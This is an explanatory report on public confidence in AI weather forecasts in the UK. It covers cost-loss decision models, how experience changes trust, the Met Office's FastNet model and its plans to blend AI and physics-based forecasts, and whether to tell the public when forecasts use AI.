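An AI model has predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than expert forecasters at most lead times for two seasons running, so public doubts about those forecasts are misplaced. Doubts about AI forecasts of wind strength are better founded, and a person in Cornwall deciding whether to secure a boat has good reason to want a physics-based forecast as well.

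AI models that produce a single forecast usually underestimate how extreme **record events** will be, so caution about those forecasts is justified. The best AI ensembles predict record heat and cold at least as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and often better, but the main tests cover only one year. Wessel and colleagues say it is still an open question whether AI models can predict hurricanes or rainfall more extreme than any in the historical record.

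## What could low confidence cost, and how might experience change it?

A storm forecast prevents damage only if somebody acts on it, for example by moving the car or cancelling a trip. In *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a Met Office review of research on how people use forecasts, Mylne (2023) writes that "a forecast is useless without a decision", though the decision may be to go ahead as planned. In the Met Office's commentary on the survey, its Chief AI Officer, Kirstine Dale, says of AI that better forecasts lose much of their value if people don't trust them enough to act.

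### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if bad weather comes. Without the precaution, the average loss is p × L, where p is the chance of the bad weather. Taking the precaution is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, which gives the rule:

protect if p > C / L

The 25% threshold for moving the village fête indoors, for example, is £1,000 / £4,000.

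People apply the rule to the probability they believe, which may not be the one in the forecast. A simple way to represent partial belief is to mix the forecast with the usual risk for the time of year:

believed probability = w × forecast probability + (1 − w) × usual risk

Here w is the weight a person gives the forecast, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for accepting it completely.

A hypothetical market trader loses £300 by staying at home and would lose £1,000 by setting up a stall in a gale. C/L is 0.3, so staying at home loses less on average when the chance of a gale is above 30%. Gales hit 5% of market days, and the forecast for tomorrow gives a 60% chance of one. A trader who gives the forecast a weight of 0.8, and the 5% average the remaining 0.2, believes the chance is 49% and stays at home. If the forecast's weight is 0.4, the trader believes the chance is 27% and sets up the stall.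 These weights are invented. The survey's 80% and 40% are shares of people who said they would be confident, and they don't show how far any one person would discount a forecast.

The two traders disagree only when the forecast chance of a gale is between about 36% and 68%. Both stay at home above that range and go to market below it. They would also both buy a cheaper precaution if £100 bought complete protection, because a believed chance of 27% would be more than enough to justify it. Low confidence therefore does the most harm when a precaution is expensive and the forecast is well short of certain, as when a family must decide whether to leave home before a possible flood.

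Low confidence can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose there are 20 gales in 400 market days, and the old forecast gives a 60% chance of a gale on 20 days and is right on 12 of them. A trader who stays at home on those 20 days loses £6,000 in takings and £8,000 in the eight gales that the forecast missed, a total of £14,000. A better forecast gives a 60% chance on 25 days and catches 15 of the gales, which reduces the total loss to £12,500. But if the better forecast comes from an AI model and the trader gives it a weight of 0.4, the trader sets up the stall every day and loses £20,000. That is £6,000 more than with the old forecast, or four times the £1,500 that the better one could have saved.

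The rule assumes that people want the lowest average cost, but many have good reason to want something else. *What determines perceived value of seasonal climate forecasts?* (Millner and Washington, 2011) includes users' wealth and dislike of risk in its model of what a forecast is worth to them. If a single gale would bankrupt a trader, they should stay at home even when the probability of one is much lower than 30%. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, add that psychological factors can lead people to decisions quite unlike those in "rational" models. The trader's losses show how doubt could be costly, but not how often it will be.

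### Learning from a track record

The perceived value of a forecast depends on how accurate users believe it is, and that belief can change with experience. Pope, Buontempo and Economou (2017) modelled this in *Quantifying how user-interaction can modify the perception of the value*, using generic users of a climate service rather than observing real ones. In their Bayesian model, users start with a belief about the forecasts' accuracy and revise it as evidence comes in. They value a forecast by what they expect to gain from acting on it, so a user who underrates its accuracy may stop using it before finding out how good it is.

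In the model, these generic users could need 30 or more forecasts to discover what the service was worth. A conference summary of the work by Pope, Buontempo and colleagues (2017) gives the figure as "30 years or more", because it deals with seasonal forecasts. Daily weather forecasts supply 30 cases in a month, though a month of settled sunshine is much easier to forecast than a month of showers.

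It takes so many because luck can hide a forecast's quality over a short period. *Exploring constraints on the realised value of a forecast-based climate service* (2019) calculates how likely a service is to beat an alternative, given its accuracy, how common the event is, the ratio of cost to loss and how long the user sticks with it. On accuracy alone, a service that is right 80% of the time in the long run has about a one in three chance of getting seven or fewer of its first ten forecasts right.

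A small calculation shows how belief might change. Treat a person's starting belief as a set of imaginary past forecasts. Someone with no strong view of AI forecasts might begin as if they had seen four right and four wrong, an expected accuracy of 50%. If 17 of the next 20 are right, the new estimate is:

(4 + 17) / (8 + 20) = 21/28 = 75%

Someone who acted as if they had already seen 40 right forecasts and 40 wrong ones would also start at 50%, but the same 20 forecasts would move them only to 57%. If the public's doubt is mostly what Pope calls "rational scepticism", most people should be closer to the person with eight imaginary forecasts, and a few weeks of good forecasts could change their minds. People who doubt the forecasts because of a settled dislike of AI would take much longer.

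In this calculation, one more wrong forecast lowers the estimate only from 75% to 72%. But a person who loses a roof in a gale after a forecast of light winds is unlikely to count it as one miss among 29. If they give it the weight of ten ordinary misses, their estimate drops to 55%. Returning to 75% would then take 30 correct forecasts in a row, or about 75 forecasts if 85% of them were right.

The tenfold weight is invented, but the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people do judge machines harshly. *To run or not to run*, a paper on AI disaster alerts, cites earlier research in which people were often harder on AI failures than on human errors when the stakes were high, because they had expected AI to be more accurate. The misses people remember are also likely to involve extreme weather, which single AI forecasts tend to underestimate.

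Extreme weather is rare, so most people see too few red warnings to judge how reliable they are. They have to judge severe forecasts by everyday ones, and the survey's equal ratings for the two suggest that they already do. This could eventually make people too confident in AI forecasts, because a year of accurate temperatures on a phone is little evidence that the same model can predict the peak winds of a January storm.

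False alarms can also wear down confidence, though perhaps less than in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants received advice on when to put down salt against ice. For some, 29 of 45 salting recommendations were false alarms (64%), and for others 38 of 56 were (68%). Those with more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made decisions that cost them more. The researchers called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor". By the cost-loss rule, advice that is right 32% of the time is still worth following if the precaution costs less than 32% of the loss.

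Participants in that experiment were more willing to follow the advice when it came with the probability of freezing. This result agrees with Mylne's review, which relies heavily on a survey of 327 studies. Nearly all the relevant studies found that people given probabilities made better decisions, trusted the information more or understood it better than people given a plain statement of what would happen. A probability also lets the trader and the fête organiser apply their own thresholds to the same forecast.

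People's view of how accurate forecasts are can change even when the forecasts' actual accuracy doesn't. Mylne notes that people tend to see a forecast with a higher probability as more accurate, so a 70% chance of sun may seem more accurate than a 30% chance of rain. People can also disagree about whether a forecast was wrong. If rain forecast for two o'clock arrives at four, someone whose picnic starts at four will think the forecast failed, while a gardener may not notice the delay. In *Which forecast errors matter most?*, Sauter and Wapler (2026) asked the public separately about errors in timing, place, intensity and persistence.

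Pope and colleagues argue that people need not wait for 30 forecasts. Perceived accuracy could move closer to measured accuracy fairly quickly if the provider and users discuss what the forecast contains, how to present it and how much risk each user will accept. Their conference summary stresses "clearly and honestly demonstrating the accuracy" of the information for what users need it to do. In the calculation above, showing someone the results of 20 past forecasts could have the same effect as 20 new ones, but only if they believe the results. People who distrust the provider may well not believe them, and we can't use the model to estimate how many real users would be persuaded.

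### What people did when warnings came

After severe weather, the Met Office surveys people in the area it warned. The table shows its results for the extreme heat of June 2026, along with results for two storms that it reported in an article on its preparedness campaign. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Warning | Aware of it | Took action, among those aware | Aware and took action |
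|---|---|---|---|
| Storm Éowyn, red, January 2025 | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Storm Amy, amber, October 2025 | 92% | 90% | 83% |
| Extreme heat, red, June 2026 | 96% | 97% | 93% |

These are people's own accounts, and some may have claimed precautions they didn't take. The Met Office's examples of action during Storm Amy are preparing a power cut kit, staying inside and securing loose items, none of which takes much effort or money. People can also feel a heatwave, so some would have closed the curtains without any warning.

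Even so, the share of people who acted on the heat warning is higher than the roughly 80% of UK adults who are confident in physics-based forecasts. If people in the warned area resembled the rest of the public, at least 13 in 100 acted without being confident in the forecasts behind the warning. This fits the cost-loss rule, because a bottle of water is worth carrying even if the warning is probably exaggerated. The confidence survey therefore doesn't show that only 40% of people would act on a warning based on an AI forecast.

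United Nations University's *UK Heatwave* (2026) reports a much lower response to England's Heat-Health Alerts, which are separate from the Met Office's warnings. In its national survey, seven in ten people had come across an alert, and 41% of those did nothing to protect themselves. So about 41% of all adults both saw an alert and acted, less than half the Met Office's figure for June. The usual reason for doing nothing was that people didn't think they were at risk. Only 18% thought heat was a high risk, and around 30% knew little or nothing about how to protect themselves.

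Part of the difference comes from who answered and what they had seen. The Met Office surveyed people in an area covered by a red warning, the most serious kind. An article on the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb reports that many people act on heat-health alerts only when they reach red. It also reports that older people and lower-income households were less likely to see the alerts, and more confidence in the forecast would not help people who never received them.

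In *Can't act or won't act?*, Taylor, Siu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,100 members of the UK public why they had chosen not to act on severe weather warnings when they could have. The most common reason was that the warning seemed irrelevant to them (41%), followed by perceived inaccuracy (18%). Doubts about AI would probably add to that 18%, which is a real problem but not the largest one. Many people also face practical obstacles. A quarter said it would be difficult to change their working patterns, 23% lacked the transport to leave home in a flood or wildfire, and 22% would struggle to find somewhere cool in hot weather.

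Responses to weather warnings also differ by age. The Met Office's *Young people most likely to act on weather warnings after record summer* (2026) makes a weaker claim in its summary than in its headline, describing 18 to 24-year-olds as "among the most engaged" in following warnings and advice. The PreventionWeb article also found 18 to 25-year-olds more likely to act on a yellow heat alert. Yet Taylor and colleagues found that younger people more often had trouble cancelling travel or avoiding severe weather at work. Young people may therefore be more willing to follow advice but less able to do so. None of these findings shows whether they are also more willing to rely on AI.

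One of the main attractions of AI models is that they can give useful forecasts further ahead, but *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment in which people changed their behaviour more when the warning came closer to the event. Describing the likely impacts as well as the weather made no difference. The experiment suggests that fear of an imminent threat moves people to act. An extra day's notice may therefore be more useful to a council arranging shelters than to a household that will wait until the evening before to prepare.

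The confidence gap still matters despite the high response to red warnings. In a warned area with a million people, if the share of people aware of the warning who act on it fell from 97% to 92%, 48,000 fewer people would take precautions. They might also be the people facing the most expensive decisions, which a small loss of confidence is enough to change.

### The method or the institution

The Met Office issues red warnings under its own name, and most people don't know which model produced the forecast behind them. More than half of those who heard about the Storm Amy warning heard about it from television, 49% from social media and 39% from the radio. The people who secured their bins were responding to the warning, and to whoever told them about it, far more than to the forecasting method.

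The Met Office says over 80% of the public trust it, which is close to the share of people confident in physics-based forecasts. The similarity may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if many respondents rated the forecasts they already get from the Met Office based on their opinion of the organisation. In the Chinese experiment, people trusted government warnings more than AI ones, which also fits this explanation.

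Evidence from health information suggests that a label doesn't necessarily outweigh quality. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* varied each text's real source and its label separately, so some human texts were labelled as AI and some language model texts as human. The AI label lowered average trust by 0.11 points for human texts and 0.14 for the language model's texts. But people trusted the language model's texts more under either label. When the labels were accurate, the language model's texts scored 3.78 and the human texts 3.67. However, readers could judge a health article as they read it, while people can't judge a storm forecast until they see whether the storm arrives.

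None of this research compares how people respond to the same Met Office warning with and without a statement that an AI model contributed to it. The statement would most likely reduce confidence by less than the 40-point gap suggests, because people would still have the Met Office's record to go on. Someone who applied that record to its AI forecasts might start as if they had seen 80 correct forecasts and 20 wrong ones. If they then counted one miss as ten, their estimate would fall from 80% to 73%, a much smaller drop than from 75% to 55%.

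The Met Office would be risking that record, though. If people judge every forecast by the institution that issues it, a bad failure by an AI model would also reduce their trust in warnings made without AI. Dale calls the possible loss of "hard-won public trust" a significant consideration in planning any change.

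## How is the Met Office introducing AI, and what could raise confidence?

In August 2026, AI did not yet make the central prediction in the Met Office's routine forecasts. Two papers that its scientists co-wrote in October give no sign that this has changed. One is about an experimental version of the Met Office's own AI model, and the other tests whether an AI ensemble would improve UK forecasts.

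The Met Office had already used machine learning for years to correct the output of physics-based models. In 2026 it launched what it calls its most significant scientific upgrade in more than three years. Its *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview* lists changes to the physics-based models, data assimilation and correction software, but no AI model.

### FastNet

The Met Office's own AI model is FastNet, named after a sea area in the Shipping Forecast. The Met Office has been developing it since 2023 with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (Daub, Dunstan and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version.

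FastNet treats the atmosphere as a network of linked points. For each six-hour step, it transfers the current weather from a grid with points about 104 km apart to a coarser mesh. Every mesh point is linked to its neighbours, and some are also linked to points thousands of kilometres away. Over 16 rounds, FastNet updates the values at each point using those at linked points, so conditions over the Atlantic can affect the forecast for Leeds within a few rounds. It then converts the result into a change at each point on the original grid and adds that change to the current weather.

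This version of the model predicts 72 values at each grid point, including temperature, wind, humidity and pressure, but not rainfall.

In tests on 2022 weather, FastNet had smaller errors than the Met Office's physics-based global model for nearly all the variables compared, up to seven days ahead. The main exception was a measure of the large-scale pressure pattern, which the physics-based model predicted better for the first four days. FastNet did not perform as well as GraphCast.

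The comparison gave FastNet advantages it would not have in daily forecasting. FastNet started from the ERA5 reanalysis, which can use observations that arrive too late for a live forecast, while the physics-based model started from the analysis available at the time. Daub and colleagues also scored both on a grid with points about 170 km apart, which hides most of the physics-based model's finer detail. They concluded that FastNet needed more testing with forecasts started from live analyses before the Met Office could confidently use it in operations.

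In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) tried to make the forecasts more physically realistic by changing how they are scored in training. One change scores wind speed separately from direction, which removes much of the incentive to predict winds that are too weak. Without it, if a 20 m/s wind is equally likely to come from the south-west or the north-west, a model that minimises squared error in the wind's east–west and north–south parts will predict the average, a west wind of 14 m/s. Another change penalises maps with too little fine detail, and a third penalises errors in how sharply values change from place to place.

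For Hurricane Ian in 2022, the version trained with a reward for fine detail predicted peak winds better than the original from about five days ahead, though both predicted too high a central pressure. For Storm Ciarán, the original produced a false honeycomb pattern in winds calculated from its pressure maps. The version trained on how values change across the map didn't produce the pattern, but its long-range forecasts put the storm too far west. Version 1.1 combines all three changes, and its average errors are similar to the original's. Dunstan and colleagues call the work a proof of principle.

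Anyone can download version 1.1 of the AI weather model FastNet-global. The Met Office and The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Card for FastNet-global* lists operational forecasting and public warnings as outside the model's intended use, and mentions a second version in development.

A UK version of FastNet could eventually be more useful to the public. In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026) describe an experimental FastNet that forecasts rain and has grid points 1.5 km apart over the UK. They trained three versions and ran each on weather from 2023. The version that forecast rain best was trained by comparing forecast and actual maps at several scales, which penalised it for blurring bands of showers. Even this version underestimated the heaviest rain at short range. Its forecasts also come in six-hour steps,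 which are too coarse to show when a shower will reach Leeds.

### The plan for a blend

The Met Office doesn't intend FastNet to replace its physics-based models. It expects future systems to combine the two, partly because AI models may struggle with rare or extreme events. Its head has taken a similar position, according to the headline of ECMWF's interview, *AI weather forecasts can't stand alone for now*.

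A blend can be more accurate than either of its parts. Suppose a physics-based forecast for Leeds is 12 °C, an AI forecast is 17 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 14 °C. A blend that gives the physics-based forecast 80% of the weight predicts 13 °C, which is closer than both. If w is the weight on the first forecast:

blend's squared error = w × (first error)² + (1 − w) × (second error)² − w(1 − w) × (difference between forecasts)²

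In the example, this is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 − 0.16 × 25 = 1. The subtracted term grows as the forecasts differ more, which helps explain why ECMWF's AI model improved the Australian blend even where that model wasn't the most accurate.

In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) used the IMPROVER software to combine the Met Office's physics-based UK ensemble with ECMWF's AI ensemble for UK forecasts. They gave 80% of the weight to whichever ensemble was better at each forecast range. From November 2024 to January 2025, the UK ensemble predicted temperature better for the first four days and the AI ensemble did better on day five. The blend beat both on all five days. It also did best for temperature in July 2025, and the winter results for wind speed were similar.

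These results support blending, but they don't show that the second model has to be an AI one. Adding ECMWF's physics-based ensemble to the UK ensemble also worked well. Blending ECMWF's two ensembles with each other worked less well, because their errors were too alike. The researchers used the test period itself to decide which model got the larger weight, which may make the blend look slightly better than it is. They didn't test rain forecasts.

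Meteorologists would still have a role in forecasting. The Met Office's Expert Weather Hub, a team of experienced forecasters, advises on changes to model output. In the Met Office's *How will AI weather forecasts make maximum impacts for users?*, Steve Ramsdale, a Principal Operational Meteorologist, describes plans to consult people from different professions about how forecasters and AI should share the work.

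An early prototype for automated writing shows why people are still needed. According to Government Transformation's *Case study*, it took under five minutes to do a task that takes an expert from a few hours to a day, but was only 52% to 62% accurate.

### Testing in a parallel suite

The Met Office tests a new forecasting system by running it beside the current one. The Met Office's *Parallel Suite 43 release notes* describe such upgrades as typically happening twice a year. For an AI model, the process would probably go like this:

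1. Researchers test the model on past weather that they left out of its training. A team called Research to Operations brings together the changes that are ready and prepares them for live running.
2. The new system makes forecasts from live data every day. The public continues to receive forecasts from the current system.
3. Scientists compare both sets of forecasts with the weather that followed. Operational forecasters, who work with the team, can point out problems that average scores miss, such as rain that looks unrealistic on a map.
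4. Organisations that feed Met Office data into their own software get time to prepare. PS47, for example, included test feeds of 14-day forecasts, and the Met Office told some users that they might need to adapt to new time steps.
5. If the new system passes, it becomes the operational suite and the public starts to receive its forecasts.

Running the two systems together is fairer than comparing this winter's forecasts with last winter's, because both face the same weather. It also makes small improvements easier to detect. A rough guide to the number of days needed is:

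days ≈ (1.96 × typical variation in the daily difference / average difference)²

If the new system's temperature errors are 0.1 degrees smaller on average than the old system's, and the daily difference between their errors typically varies by 0.5 degrees, about 96 days of forecasts are enough to detect the improvement. In practice it takes longer, because a week of settled weather may provide little more evidence than a single day.

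Rare weather is a bigger problem because a storm that occurs once in ten years has only about a 5% chance of arriving during a six-month trial. The parallel suite can therefore show that an AI model handles ordinary weather well, but most of the evidence about extremes has to come from tests on past storms.

The length of a trial should depend on how much is changing. The Met Office says its new supercomputer ran alongside the old one for just over a month before taking over. It plans a four-year evaluation for its next generation of physics-based models. An AI model has more in common with a new generation of models than with a new computer. In its accounts of FastNet, the Met Office doesn't give a launch date or say what results the model must achieve first.

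FastNet is already in a simpler trial. The Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* shows a daily three-day forecast from FastNet beside one from the physics-based global model. Both forecasts start from the same live analysis, which removes one weakness of the 2022 comparison. The Met Office calls the trial non-operational and tells people not to use it for decisions.

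### Which measures might work

Published comparisons are the most promising way to reassure people who doubt AI forecasts because they have no experience of them. Pope told TechRadar that the Met Office needs to show the value of new methods "in ways that matter to people". FastNet's daily maps don't do this yet, because two world maps of temperature and wind may look almost identical, and few people could tell from them which forecast to rely on.

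A record of local frosts would be more useful. Suppose Leeds had 20 frosts last winter, and the current system predicted 15 of them and gave six false alarms, while the blend predicted 17 and gave five. A gardener could understand that without knowing what a root mean square error is. The Met Office would have to choose the measures before seeing the results and publish the bad results too, so that it couldn't select only the flattering ones.

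Outside checks would also help. *WP-MIP* (2026) describes a project that will collect physics-based, AI and hybrid forecasts in one database for other researchers to evaluate, so people needn't rely only on a developer's assessment of its own model. The World Meteorological Organization supports the project, and the Met Office is involved.

Professional forecasters also seem to want evidence before they trust AI. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (*Weather and Forecasting*, 2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 US forecasters about experimental AI products that predicted large hail or storm type. The forecasters read a short introduction and rated each product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then read more about the product, including its training and past performance, and sorted each piece of information by whether it increased their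 trust, reduced it or made no difference.

Cains and colleagues concluded that forecasters come to see AI guidance as trustworthy over time rather than immediately. This supports giving Met Office forecasters a long trial before the public sees any change. But the researchers interviewed forecasters rather than following them for months, so they didn't measure trust as it grew. The interviews probably overlap with those by Wirz and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent. The interviews also took place before AI models such as ECMWF's entered regular service.

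Peer review is likely to have less direct effect on public confidence. Dale says that peer-reviewed science backs everything the Met Office does, and the paper on FastNet 1.1 appeared in the same journal as the confidence survey. Reviewers can catch errors in tests and exaggerated conclusions, which protects the public even if nobody outside the field reads the paper, but they can't show people that next week's forecast will be right.

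Visible human oversight could reassure people who imagine a machine working alone, although mentioning a human had only a small effect in one of the label experiments. The Met Office would also have to describe that oversight accurately. Meteorologists can discuss a red warning in detail, but they can't check every hourly symbol for every town, so telling app users that "an expert checked this forecast" would often be untrue. The Met Office could instead explain that meteorologists monitor the system and decide on severe weather warnings.

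Introducing AI gradually limits the harm if something goes wrong. The Met Office could begin by giving an AI model a small weight in temperature forecasts, where the evidence is strongest, and leave strong winds until later. But people may not notice the change. Someone who spends a year unknowingly using forecasts that blend in AI has no reason to think better of AI, even if they found the forecasts accurate.

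### What to tell people

Once an AI model joins the blend, the Met Office will have to decide how to describe the forecast. One reason to label it as using AI is honesty, since people may reasonably want to know how advice that affects their safety is made. A label also lets them connect a good forecast with the method that produced it. Think Digital Partners' *Making AI work in public services* (2026) reports that at a public-sector event in March 2026, where Dale also spoke, another panellist urged people who use AI to say so and "own it". The panellist was talking about using AI at work, not about weather forecasts.

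The argument against labelling is that it could make a better forecast less useful. In the 2025 experiments, AI labels lowered confidence in health information and online articles. If a label did the same for a flood warning, some people might fail to act. A label could also mislead readers about how the Met Office made the forecast. The Met Office doesn't normally tell app users which physics-based model produced a forecast, so it could argue that AI needs no special treatment.

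Leaving out the label carries a different risk, that people will find out later. There is little evidence on how they would react. The twelve US forecasters who were told only later that AI was involved took it well, but they were experts, and nothing had gone wrong. Public confidence would face a much harder test if the Met Office missed a storm and a newspaper then reported that AI had been involved all along. The Met Office could hardly keep the change secret, because it publishes notes on its upgrades and its scientists publish their research.

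Blending AI and physics-based forecasts makes labelling harder still. With the weights that Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used, a temperature forecast issued on Monday would be 80% physics-based for Tuesday to Friday and 80% AI for Saturday. In the forecast issued on Tuesday, Saturday would be mostly physics-based too. The label "AI forecast" would be wrong for most of the days shown, and a separate label for each day would keep changing for reasons that few readers would care about. "Hybrid" is no clearer, because people sometimes use it for any mixture of machine learning and physics, as Shipway and colleagues note.

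The Met Office would probably do better to explain how it uses AI across the whole service than to label individual forecasts. It could announce the change in advance and put a short note in the app, such as "We combine physics-based and AI models. See how accurate our forecasts have been." A link could show how much weight each type of model gets. This would be open about the use of AI without suggesting that a chatbot wrote the forecast. The Met Office could test the note by showing it to a random half of app users and comparing how many in each half act on a forecast.

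### Repeating the survey

The Met Office plans to repeat its confidence survey but hasn't given a date. With 6,000 respondents in each survey, the margin of error for a change from 40% would be about 1.8 points, or 2.5 with the earlier allowance for weighting. A rise to 45% would therefore be more than chance, provided the questions and recruitment method stayed the same.

If the new survey found that confidence had risen, it wouldn't show why. People might have seen good forecasts or become more comfortable with AI in general. The survey could test one of the proposed measures directly by showing a random half of respondents a record of the forecasts' accuracy before they answer. It should also ask about blended forecasts, because the Met Office intends to provide them.

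The Met Office has a stake in the survey's results. It wrote the survey, is developing an AI model and will decide how to use it. It also offers services to businesses and promotes itself as the forecaster people can rely on. The line "When it really matters, it's always the Met Office" appears in *How Met Office weather and climate intelligence powers government and industry*, a Government Technology article featuring its chief customer officer.

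The Met Office could benefit from either public doubt or public confidence in AI forecasts. Doubt could help it against competitors that rely on AI alone, and strengthen its case for keeping physics-based models and meteorologists, but would be a problem once it added AI to its own forecasts. Nothing in the published results suggests that the Met Office slanted the first survey either way. It would have a clearer reason to hope for a rise in confidence in a second survey, held after it had spent money on adding AI. It could address this conflict of interest by publishing the questions and planned analysis in advance and releasing the anonymised answers, or by having an outside organisation run the survey.
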